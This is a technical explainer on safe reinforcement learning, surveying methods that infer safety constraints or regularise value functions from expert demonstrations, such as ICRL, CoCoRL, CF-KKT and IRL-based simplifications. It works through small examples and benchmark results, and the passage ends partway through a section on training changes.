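# Learning Safe Behaviour from Demonstrations: Inferring Constraints or Regularising the Value Function

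## What is a safety constraint, and what do demonstrations reveal about it?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or driving software, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward usually describes the task, such as reaching a goal, pushing a box or saving time. It seldom covers everything the agent must avoid along the way, and an agent that only maximises reward will go through a hazard if doing so earns more. A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that holds no matter how much reward the agent could gain by breaking it.

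Engineers can write some safety constraints by hand, such as a maximum motor torque, but many others are hard to specify. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the right gap between cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather at high speed. A practised driver keeps the right gap without being able to state the rule, so it is much easier to record the driver than to write the rule down. A demonstration is a recording of this kind, a sequence of states and actions by an expert who is assumed to behave safely, usually with no labels marking what was dangerous.

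### The decision problem, with and without a constraint

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. It also has a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count for γᵗ of its face value. A policy π is a rule, possibly a randomised one, for choosing an action in each state. The return is the discounted total of the rewards, and a policy's expected return is

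R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same expectation with the first state and action fixed. It is the total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act well by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating Q-values from experience.

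The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s, a), which charges unsafe states or actions, and a budget d, the total charge allowed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes it as the typical formulation of safe reinforcement learning. The problem becomes

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where C(π) is the expected discounted total of the costs, built exactly like R(π). A problem may have several cost functions, each with its own budget, but one is enough to show how the machinery works.

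The budget d determines whether the constraint is hard or soft. If costs are never negative and d is 0, the constraint is hard, because a policy with any chance of entering a costly state violates it. A positive budget makes the constraint soft, which calls for some caution because the limit applies to an average. Liu and colleagues note that a soft constraint permits visits to very costly states if they are rare enough. For example, if a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, a policy that collides in one run out of ten satisfies the constraint, ignoring discounting. Discounting loosens the limit further, since with γ at 0.99 a collision at step 100 counts for only about 0.37.

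### Putting a price on cost

Many solvers turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by charging the agent for cost. The charge enters through the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price per unit of cost and is never negative. For a fixed price this is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, and any standard algorithm can work on it. The solver then moves the price, up when the current policy overspends its budget and down when there is budget to spare.

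Penalising cost recovers the constrained optimum because the constrained problem can be written as a linear programme. A policy affects total reward and cost only through how often it visits each state and action. The achievable visiting frequencies form a convex set, and both totals are linear on that set. For linear programmes, the best penalised value equals the best constrained value when the penalty has the right weight.

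This equality is called a zero duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for bounded rewards and costs, provided that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. A hard constraint cannot meet this condition because its limit is zero and costs are never negative, but the equality still holds by linear-programming duality when there are finitely many states and actions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the equality can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

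### Two routes to a goal

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how a penalty can enforce a constraint. An agent can reach its goal by route A, which gives a reward of 2 but crosses a forbidden cell, or by route B, which gives a reward of 1 and avoids the cell. Entering the cell has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, route A is worth 2 − λ and route B is worth 1, so the agent correctly takes B whenever λ is above 1.

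If the constraint is softened to a budget of 0.25, the best policy takes route A a quarter of the time and earns 1.25 on average. The best Lagrange multiplier is exactly 1, and at that value the two routes tie, as does every mixture of them, so the multiplier alone doesn't determine how often to use A. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a general problem. At the best multiplier, the constrained optimum always maximises the Lagrangian, but policies that break the constraint may maximise it too. They expect such cases to be widespread, because constrained problems often need a randomised policy, while an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic solution.

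In learning from demonstrations, nobody has written down the cost, as everything above assumes. The learner sees the reward and a set of safe demonstrations, but no costs, no budget and usually no examples of unsafe behaviour, which are hard to collect without causing the harm that the constraint is meant to prevent. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, state this version of the problem in full and add that the demonstrations should be at least locally optimal, meaning that no small change to them would earn more reward without breaking the constraint.

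Suppose the learner knows the two payoffs and watches the expert take route B. Route A must have some drawback, which we can model as a penalty p for entering the cell. The expert's choice makes sense if 2 − p is less than 1, so p must be greater than 1. At exactly 1, the expert would have no reason to prefer either route. The demonstration therefore sets a lower bound on the penalty but no upper bound, since 1.01, 1,000 and an outright ban all explain the choice equally well.

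Demonstrations give evidence through both what the expert did and what the expert passed up. The expert took route B, so under a hard constraint every state on it must be allowed. Under a soft constraint the inference is weaker, since the expert may have used part of a budget there. Yue and colleagues reason that if an action would earn more reward than the expert's own and the expert never takes it, it must violate the constraint, because otherwise the expert could have done better. Actions that earn less than the expert's choice reveal nothing about the constraint, because a sensible expert would avoid them whether or not they were dangerous.

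Inferring constraints from forgone reward assumes that the expert would have found any better route that was allowed. If a third, perfectly safe route paid 1.5 and the expert had never found it, the same reasoning would mark it as forbidden. With real demonstrators, it is hard to tell how much reward they forgo because of the constraint and how much because they are clumsy. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded people steering simulated robots by keyboard in four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In one navigation task the human runs earned 11.39 at zero cost, while a standard algorithm with no constraint earned 27.47 at a cost of 49.15. The people appear to have given up reward to stay safe, though some of the shortfall may come from the keyboard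 control. In a pushing task the people earned 7.46 and the unconstrained algorithm only 1.50, so the same comparison there gives no sign that the people gave up any reward.

The assumption that the learner knows the reward is also disputed. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) describes it as often unrealistic, since recorded drivers have different destinations and styles. Without the reward, however, a learner cannot easily tell whether a driver took a detour to avoid a danger or out of preference. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason why most work in the area assumes a known reward.

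### Why copying the expert is not enough

The obvious way to use recordings of a careful expert is to copy the expert's behaviour. Behaviour cloning does this with supervised learning, taking the state as input and the expert's action as the correct output. It requires no reward, cost or exploration, and it remains the most widely used way to learn from recorded demonstrations alone.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, points out that training covers the states in the recordings but not the states that the policy's own errors lead to. One error puts the clone in an unfamiliar state, where another error is more likely. Suppose that a clone errs with probability 0.001 at each step and earns nothing more once it has erred. On a task of 100 steps worth 1 each, it loses about 5 on average. On a task of 200 steps, it loses about 19, so doubling the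 length nearly quadruples the loss.

Researchers are still working out how much a copied policy's errors can grow over the course of a task. The classic worst-case bound grows with the square of the task's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reduces this to linear growth for deterministic experts, provided that the copy is trained with the logarithmic loss, one policy is used for every time step, and the class of candidate policies contains the expert's. This result is less informative for machines with continuous controls, such as a steering angle. For those, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which the copy's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the task's length, even when the system damps disturbances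 by itself and the expert is smooth.

The lower bound applies to any method that learns from expert data alone and returns a smooth, simple policy, including reinforcement learning from a fixed expert data set. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid it, as can ordinary cloning when the expert's data are spread out enough. The bound also describes the worst case, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error with length when they tested cloning on a simulated walking robot with continuous controls.

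Safety depends less on the average loss than on where a slip leads. The training objective in behavioural cloning penalises a slip towards the forbidden cell as much as an equal slip away from it, because the recordings contain no evidence that the cell is worse than any other place the expert did not go.

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the quality of the demonstrations, including their mistakes, limits even a perfect imitator's performance. To do better than the demonstrations, according to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the learner needs a criterion for measuring and improving its performance, such as a reward. Imitation is even more limited on new tasks. A policy cloned from a driver who only goes to the office cannot drive to the airport, though the rules of the road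 are the same on both trips. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that an imitator can take on a new task only if an expert demonstrates it, and suggests learning only the safety part from the expert.

### Two ways to extract the safety part

One approach, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), makes the constraint explicit. It infers a cost function from the reward and the demonstrations, then optimises the reward subject to the constraint this cost defines. In the two-route example, it would assign a cost to the cell and solve the resulting CMDP, which sends the agent down route B.

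Constraint inference and constrained solving are normally two parts of one method. A CMDP solver needs a cost function to measure how much cost the current policy incurs, because it uses that measurement to decide whether to raise or lower the Lagrange multiplier. The demonstrations contain no cost measurements, so inference has to supply the function. In most ICRL methods, the two parts alternate. The learner solves for the best policy under its current guess at the constraint, compares that policy with the demonstrations, and revises the guess. Some versions have no separate multiplier and include the penalty p directly in the reward as a reward correction, so an ordinary unconstrained algorithm can solve the problem.

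The other approach never writes a constraint down. Papadopoulos and Vouros neither infer a constraint set nor solve a CMDP in their algorithm, SafeQIL. They work on the Q-values directly, adding terms to the training that hold the estimates down in states outside the support of the demonstrations, that is, outside the set of states that the demonstrations cover. The forbidden cell lies outside it. If training keeps the Q-value of stepping into the cell below what route B earns, the agent takes route B, and the question of whether the true penalty was 1.01 or 1,000 does not come up. (The names are no guide here: SafeQIL stands for Safe Q Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning, although it recovers no constraint.)

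Both approaches use the reward as well as the expert's data, and most of the methods also let the learner act in the environment during training. This extra information may help them avoid the problems of cloning. However, Zhang and colleagues object that online exploration can violate the constraint the learner is trying to discover, and that the main existing offline alternative still relies on recordings from policies that may have violated it. SafeQIL also collects its own experience during training, so a learner of either kind may have to enter the forbidden cell before it has any reason to avoid it.

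## How are constraints inferred from demonstrations?

Most methods infer constraints from the rewards that a careful expert passes up. These methods need a rule for how strongly each missed reward counts as evidence of a constraint. They also need a criterion for when to stop adding constraints, because forbidding everything the expert did not do would fit any set of demonstrations perfectly.

### The constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely

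Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem as one of probability. They assume an expert who favours trajectories with more reward but does not always find the best one. The probability of a trajectory ξ is then

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z if the constraints allow ξ, and 0 if they forbid it.

Here R(ξ) is the total reward along the trajectory, and β measures how closely the expert maximises it. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser. The normaliser Z is the sum of exp(β R(ξ)) over all allowed trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way of inferring rewards, and is exact only when every action has only one possible outcome. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists later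 versions for environments where actions have random outcomes.

If a demonstration breaks a new constraint, its probability drops to 0. Otherwise exp(β R(ξ)) stays the same while Z loses the term of every trajectory that the constraint forbids, so the demonstration becomes more likely. If all candidate constraints are equally plausible beforehand, the best one removes as much as possible from Z without forbidding any demonstration. Trajectories with high reward make up most of Z, so forbidding a high-reward route that the expert never took raises the likelihood a lot, while forbidding a low-reward route hardly changes it.

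In the two-route example, with β at 1, route A is worth 2 and contributes e² ≈ 7.39 to Z, while route B is worth 1 and contributes e ≈ 2.72. An expert without constraints would take B only 27% of the time, so the probability of ten demonstrations all taking B would be about two in a million. If the cell on route A is off limits, only B remains and that probability is 1. The strength of the evidence depends on how competent we assume the expert is. With β at 10, an unconstrained expert would take B about once in 22,000 runs, so a single demonstration of B would be nearly conclusive evidence of a constraint.

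Scobee and Sastry search for constraints one at a time. Each candidate is a single state, action or feature (a property of a state or action, such as a type of terrain). For each candidate, the algorithm computes what fraction of trajectories would touch it at least once if the expert obeyed only the constraints found so far. It discards every candidate that a demonstration touches and adds the remaining one with the largest fraction to the constraints. In the example, the algorithm discards the cells on route B because the expert used them, and forbids the cell on route A, which has a fraction of 0.73.

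Choosing the constraints is a version of a well-known covering problem, and after any number of steps the greedy search has ruled out at least 63% of the probability that the best constraint set of the same size could rule out. The algorithm stops when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence by less than a threshold. This divergence measures how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the observed one, and a threshold of 0.1 worked well in Scobee and Sastry's tests. In the example, forbidding the cell cuts the divergence from 1.31 to 0. If there were also a third route, worth −2, that the expert ignored, the model with the cell forbidden would already expect route B 95% of the time. Banning the third route would then reduce the divergence by only 0.05, so the algorithm would leave it open whether or not it is dangerous.

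Something similar happened in a test on a 9-by-9 grid, where simulated agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which an agent heading right would almost never do. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the data closely but forbade many things that were allowed. The threshold cannot prevent this by itself, because the divergence does not depend on the number of demonstrations. One expert who takes route B once produces the same divergence, 1.31, as a hundred experts who all take it.

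Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot cells. They had no reward function for walking, so they first inferred one from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm found the central obstacle but did not mark all of its cells, because marking some already made the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three free cells. The unmarked obstacle cells do no harm to a walker on the same path, but a robot approaching from another side could try to cross them.

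Another weakness is that the method requires every demonstration to be flawless. If one volunteer had stepped on a corner of the obstacle, the method would have removed that cell from the list of candidates.

### From a list of cells to a neural network

A walking robot has continuous joint angles and speeds, so its states cannot be listed one by one, and its transition probabilities are usually unknown. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) keeps the same likelihood but replaces the list of states with a neural network ζ(s, a). Its output, between 0 and 1, estimates whether the constraint allows action a in state s. The product of these values along a trajectory replaces the all-or-nothing rule in the formula for P(ξ), and 1 − ζ is the cost function.

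To improve the network, they follow the gradient of the log-likelihood, which works out as

(average of ∇ log ζ over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the learner's trajectories).

The learner's trajectories come from the best policy under the current constraint. Each update raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes, and the two effects cancel where both go equally often. In the two-route example, the expert never enters the cell on route A, while the learner at first enters it 73% of the time, so ζ falls there. When ζ reaches 0.5, route A has half its former weight in the probability model, and the learner takes it 58% of the time. By the time ζ is 0.01, the learner takes route A only about 3% of the time.

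Training alternates between updating the policy under the current constraints and updating the constraints. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the learner looks for the shortest path across a grid. In each round, the constraint update rules out the latest shortcut that the learner took and the expert avoided, until the learner's path matches the expert's.

Anwar and colleagues update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training. They add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, so that the learner's behaviour fits the probability formula. They want a hard constraint, but the network's output never quite reaches 1, so every policy has some cost and no policy could meet a budget of exactly zero. They therefore give the solver a small positive budget.

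Training a new policy after every change to the constraint would be very slow. Anwar and colleagues instead reuse trajectories from an older policy and apply importance sampling, which weights each old data point by how likely it would be now. The weight for a state-action pair is the new value of ζ divided by its value when the policy was trained. If ζ has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, old visits to that pair count half, because an up-to-date policy would go there less. These weights become unreliable once the old and new policies differ too much, so the method estimates the difference and trains a new policy when it passes a limit. Removing either the importance weights or the limit worsened performance on one of the simulated robots.

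To keep the network from forbidding too much, the training objective also includes a regulariser, a small penalty proportional to how far ζ falls below 1 on the expert's and the learner's trajectories. Marking a state as forbidden therefore improves the objective only if it makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely. The penalty plays the same role as the stopping threshold in the greedy search, and somebody likewise has to choose its size. Later versions also attach a degree of confidence to the inferred constraint.

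Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah, with 18 state dimensions, and Ant, with 113. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, and a hidden constraint barred them from going back past a certain line. The method matched the expert's reward on both. It also did well on a small race track where the agent is meant to drive laps but can get more reward by stepping back and forth on a single reward tile. A simpler method, which trains a classifier to separate expert trajectories from unconstrained ones, did much worse. A third method, which adds the output of a constantly retrained classifier to the reward, did equally well on these tasks but failed when the researchers transferred the learned constraints to other robots.

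These tests were favourable for constraint inference because an unconstrained robot runs straight into the forbidden region, which indicates where to look for the constraint.

### A game between the policy and the constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, wanted a guarantee about the final policy, which a likelihood does not provide. They describe constraint inference as a game. Write J(π, f) for the expected total of a function f when policy π is in charge. The game is then

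max over c, max over λ > 0, min over π of J(expert, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

The objective is the expert's return minus the learner's, where each return is reward minus a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The policy player chooses π to minimise this difference. The multiplier player adjusts λ as a constrained solver does, raising it when the learner incurs more cost than the expert. The constraint player chooses c from a fixed class of cost functions to maximise the difference, which favours a function that assigns much more cost to the learner than to the expert.

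In the two-route example, let q be the probability that the learner takes route A. If the constraint player sets c to 1 on the cell on route A, the expert's lead is (λ − 1)q. The policy player always takes route A when λ is below 1, which makes the lead negative, and switches to route B when λ is above 1, which makes it zero. No choice of c and λ can make the lead positive, because the policy player can always copy the expert. If the constraint player instead sets c to 1 on a cell on route B, the lead is −(1 + λ)q, so the policy player takes route A and the lead is at most −1. The constraint player therefore prefers to set c to 1 on the cell that the expert avoided.

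The algorithm solves the game with two nested loops. The inner loop solves a constrained problem for the current c, with the expert's own cost under c as the budget. The learner therefore only has to be as safe as the expert, which makes sense when the expert was using part of a budget. The outer loop then updates c using all the policies the learner has produced so far, which keeps the constraint from shifting to fit each new policy. Simple updates tend to make the multiplier oscillate, so Kim and colleagues use a controller that damps the oscillations. They also start each round by cloning the expert to save training time.

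Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints found along the way leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. The policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most a margin that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof assumes that the true constraint is in the class the constraint player can choose from, and it ignores the error from having a limited number of recordings. It doesn't assume that the expert is optimal, and it doesn't guarantee that the learned constraint is the true one. In one experiment, they added noise to the expert's actions. The learned constraint didn't match the true one, but the learner earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

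The method recovered the true constraint when the experts were good and the class of constraints was simple. Kim and colleagues gave a simulated ant either a speed limit or a boundary it must not cross, and had the method search for a linear function of speed or position. The learned limit converged to the real one in both cases.

The game still tends to produce overly strict constraints when all the demonstrations come from one task. The entropy bonus makes the learner visit every state it can reach, and the constraint player gains by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. Kim and colleagues address this with demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint, while each task keeps its own reward and multiplier. An expert may have no reason to enter a corridor in one task but go through it in another, which shows that the corridor is safe.

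One test used a maze in which an ant could walk through walls at a cost of 1 per step. A network trained on one task learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training one network on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real layout. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs did not work, so the tasks have to be pooled during training.

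### Reading a constraint from where the expert stops

Control engineers infer constraints using optimisation theory. A trajectory that is locally optimal under constraints must satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities. Engineers normally use these conditions to find a trajectory from known constraints, but here they use them to work out the constraints from a demonstrated trajectory.

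Suppose an expert minimises (x − 5)² subject to an unknown constraint x ≤ b, and stops at x = 3. The slope of the objective there is −4, so moving right would reduce it further. The KKT conditions require a multiplier of 4 on the constraint to cancel this slope, and a multiplier can be nonzero only when the expert is at the constraint's boundary, so b = 3. If the expert had stopped at 5, the slope would have been zero, and we would have learned only that 5 is allowed.

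*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) applies this to systems with known linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and straight-line boundaries. If we know how many boundaries there are and when the expert was touching each one, a few well-placed points of contact determine them exactly, as two points determine a line in a plane. Usually we know neither, so the method looks for the boundaries and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions. It alternates between the two, since each becomes an easy least-squares problem once the other is fixed. It adds boundaries one by one until another brings little improvement.

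They compared it with an earlier KKT method by Chou, Ozay and Berenson on a two-dimensional navigation task. With ten demonstrations, the earlier method could identify only rectangles around the recorded paths as safe. The new method correctly labelled much more of the safe area, and it mislabelled unsafe areas as safe about as rarely. On a simulated robot arm with two boundaries, a single demonstration was enough for a good estimate, even when the arm followed its planned path only roughly.

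This approach needs far less data than the neural methods, and the learner never has to try anything out. But someone must supply the dynamics and the form of the constraint. The demonstrations must also reach the constraint boundary, or the estimate can be badly off.

### Safety without knowing the reward

All the methods above assume that the reward is known. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* uses an algorithm that doesn't need a known reward, called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). CoCoRL needs demonstrations from several safe experts, who may have different goals, and a list of features (measurable quantities such as speed or leaving the road). Every unknown cost function must be a weighted sum of these features.

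CoCoRL summarises each expert by their feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. It then allows the learner any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the experts', and so lie in their convex hull.

A policy whose features are a weighted average of those in safe demonstrations is also safe, because costs are weighted sums of features. For example, one safe driver might accumulate 4 units of speeding and no tailgating, and another no speeding and 2 units of tailgating. We don't know how the true cost weighs the two habits or how large the budget is. But a policy with 2 units of speeding and 1 of tailgating is halfway between the drivers, so its cost is halfway between theirs and cannot exceed the budget, since neither of theirs does. A policy with 4 units of speeding and 2 of tailgating might well be unsafe, even though each figure occurs in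 a safe demonstration. If there are several constraints, the same argument applies to each.

The argument does not depend on the experts' rewards or on how good they are at their tasks. The hull is also the largest set of policies that we can be sure are safe, because for every policy outside it, there is some cost function under which all the experts satisfy the constraint and that policy violates it.

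The hull is a solid with flat faces, and each face corresponds to one linear cost function with its own budget. CoCoRL passes these costs and budgets to an ordinary constrained solver, along with the reward the learner should now pursue. Because CoCoRL has to estimate the feature expectations from a limited number of recordings, a policy can slightly exceed the true budget. Halving this possible excess takes four times as many recordings per expert.

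The researchers tested CoCoRL in a driving simulator on a four-way intersection, using simulated drivers with different destinations and speed preferences. The constraints covered factors such as speed, distance to other cars, crashes and leaving the road. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. When the safe set was small, the solver sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car fell back on a default controller that waits in front of the intersection and earns no reward. Policies from methods that inferred a reward instead of a constraint drove reasonably well and mostly avoided crashes, since crashes also lowered their reward. But they ignored speed limits and safe distances when doing so increased their reward.

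CoCoRL also stayed safe when the test conditions differed from the demonstrations. In one test, the demonstrations included only left and right turns, and the task was to drive straight on. In another, the demonstrations took place among defensive drivers and the test among aggressive ones. CoCoRL was compared with an idealised imitator that had perfect copies of all the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for each reward. The imitator beat CoCoRL in the original setting, but it did much worse at driving straight on and was unsafe among the aggressive drivers.

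Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to averages of past expert behaviour cannot really generalise and may do very badly on a new task. The test with driving straight on answers part of this objection. Because the hull limits feature totals rather than routes, it can contain a policy that no expert ever used. The objection is stronger when there are few demonstrations. With a single expert, the hull is a single point, so the learner may only use policies with exactly the same feature totals, and CoCoRL would be safe mainly because it allows so little.

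### Simulated violations instead of real ones

The KKT methods need known dynamics, and the neural methods learn by exploration that may be unsafe. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches in Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which learns a constraint from safe demonstrations alone.

The method first trains a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. A second network, representing the constraint, then learns from two kinds of evidence, one of which is the expert's own steps. The KKT conditions apply to these steps, so the loss adds a penalty when the network classifies one as unsafe, or when the reward's gradient there is not balanced by the gradients of the constraint and the dynamics. Another term keeps the network from placing all the expert's steps far from any boundary. The KKT conditions link all the steps of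 a trajectory, but Zhang and colleagues apply them to one step at a time. Applying them to whole trajectories produced infinite or undefined losses on two robots, and the learner's reward collapsed in the other environments.

The demonstrations give little information about behaviour the expert didn't show, so the method also generates alternative trajectories. It takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, adds random noise to the expert's actions to create 64 variations, and simulates them in the learned dynamics model. Each variation's score is the reward it collects plus an estimate of the further reward the expert would collect from its final state. If a variation scores higher than the expert's own actions do in the same model, the constraint network is trained to treat it as a violation.

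The reasoning is the same as with forgone reward, and it is guaranteed to be correct only if the expert is optimal and the model and estimates are exact. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so Zhang and colleagues checked the selected variations against the true constraints. Depending on the robot, between 92% and 100% of the variations contained a real violation.

The length of the variations mattered. In the HalfCheetah test, which constrains position, none of the variations violated the constraint on the first step, but 83% did on the last.

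Zhang and colleagues first tested how well CF-KKT could map the unsafe regions of four small mazes. On a measure of overlap between the true and learned regions, where 1 is a perfect match, CF-KKT averaged 0.71. ICSDICE, the main earlier offline method, averaged 0.43, although it had also received recordings that could contain violations. In all four mazes, a planner steering towards a goal spent less time in unsafe areas with CF-KKT's maps than with ICSDICE's. In one maze, the share fell from 17% to 4%. Even a planner given the true map spent up to 6% of its time in unsafe areas, because it cut across corners.

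They then turned to five simulated robots, each with a hidden limit. The violations below are the average number of unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The last two columns show the share of steps that the true and learned constraints allow in a separate set of 200,000 recorded steps, some of them unsafe.

| Robot and hidden limit | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Truly allowed | Allowed by CF-KKT |
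|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five robots, though the results varied widely between training runs. For the ant with a speed limit, ICSDICE's standard deviation was larger than its average. CF-KKT earned more reward on two of the robots and less on the other three. Its constraint was somewhat too strict on all five.

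Zhang and colleagues also trained the constraint network on each kind of evidence separately. With only the invented variations, it ranked safe and unsafe states well but put the boundary in the wrong place and rejected all 200,000 steps. The robots then received very little reward, and three of them had few or no violations mainly because they barely did their tasks. With only the KKT conditions, the network allowed too many steps for four of the five robots, including 99% of the steps for the ant with a speed limit. The combination works because the variations show which states are worse and the expert's steps show where the boundary must lie.

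When the form of the constraint is known and only a numerical parameter is unknown, the learned dynamics model can be combined with the older kind of KKT method. From one demonstration, this combination estimated the HalfCheetah's limit as −2.98, compared with a true value of −3. For an ant with the same limit, it estimated −2.05. Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to the ant demonstration satisfying the KKT conditions less well.

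The method needs a reward function whose slope is known, and replacing it with a learned one can increase violations. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward, its predictions did not necessarily have the right slope, and the HalfCheetah's violations rose from 54 to 134. Violations fell to 51 when they also trained the network to match the true slope, but someone who doesn't know the reward wouldn't know its slope either.

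CF-KKT learns the constraint without unsafe data, but the researchers did use such data to train the robots' policies. They took the 200,000 steps and removed those that the learned constraint rejected, as earlier work with ICSDICE had done. The maze tests are closer to what someone with only safe recordings could do, because the planner needed only the learned map.

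## Must the learner solve a constrained Markov decision process?

In most of the neural methods above, the constraint, the Lagrange multiplier and the policy all change during training, and each depends on the other two. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that the multiplier's oscillations can make training unstable.

Constrained solvers are still common. *ILCL* (2025), which infers constraints as logical formulas, trains its policy with a Lagrangian version of a standard algorithm. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also has a constrained inner step, with a cost threshold that the user chooses. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learner does not need this step.

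### Folding the price into the cost

Their argument starts from the objective of Kim and colleagues' game,

J(expert, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

in which the multiplier λ and the cost c appear only as the product λc. Suppose the learner chooses its cost function from a class that is closed under scaling, so that if the class contains c, it also contains 2c, 100c and every other non-negative multiple of c. The product λc is then a cost function in the same class, which we can call w. The learner can search for w directly and leave out the multiplier:

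max over w, min over π of J(expert, r − w) − J(π, r − w).

The two games have the same value. Fixing λ at 1 turns the longer game into the shorter one, so the longer game's value is at least as high. But every choice of λ and c in the longer game corresponds to the choice w = λc in the shorter one, so the longer game's value is no higher.

In the two-route example, a cost of 0.5 on the forbidden cell with a Lagrange multiplier of 4 has the same effect as a cost of 2 with a multiplier of 1. Both take 2 off the value of route A and send the learner down route B. If the cost function is fixed in advance, only the multiplier can adjust, but a learner that can rescale the cost doesn't need a separate multiplier.

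This leaves two nested optimisations instead of three. The resulting game is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in which the learner already knows part of the reward. Hugessen and colleagues also prove that if rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, any solution of the IRL game solves the constrained game.

The shorter game loses Kim and colleagues' guarantee about the final policy, because that guarantee requires an upper limit on costs and a class that is closed under scaling has none. Hugessen and colleagues reply that the guarantee often does not cover methods with large neural networks anyway.

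Yue and colleagues call the simplified method inverse reward correction. The learner adds a correction Δr to the known reward r, and the correction is acceptable if the expert's policy is optimal for r + Δr. In the notation above, Δr is −w. Ordinary IRL would infer the whole reward without using the known reward, so the learner would have no separate correction to add to the reward of a new task.

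### Three changes to the training

In earlier tests, plain IRL had done worse than constrained methods. Hugessen and colleagues wondered whether some of the constrained methods' advantage came from implementation details unrelated to the multiplier.

Like Anwar and colleagues, they alternate between updating the policy and updating the cost, but their policy maximises the reward minus the learned cost, with no multiplier to adjust.

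One of their changes concerns the range of the cost. A learned cost should only ever discourage the learner, so it should not be negative. Classifier-based methods ensure this because their outputs lie between 0 and 1, but a class of functions with that limit is not closed under scaling. The basic version of the new method, IRL-Base, clips the cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards. Clipping can stall training, since a network whose output is past the limit gets no signal about how to change. The improved version drops the clipping, uses an output function that shrinks negative values, and adds a penalty to the loss:

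average of w(s, a)² over the expert's data, with a weight of 0.1.

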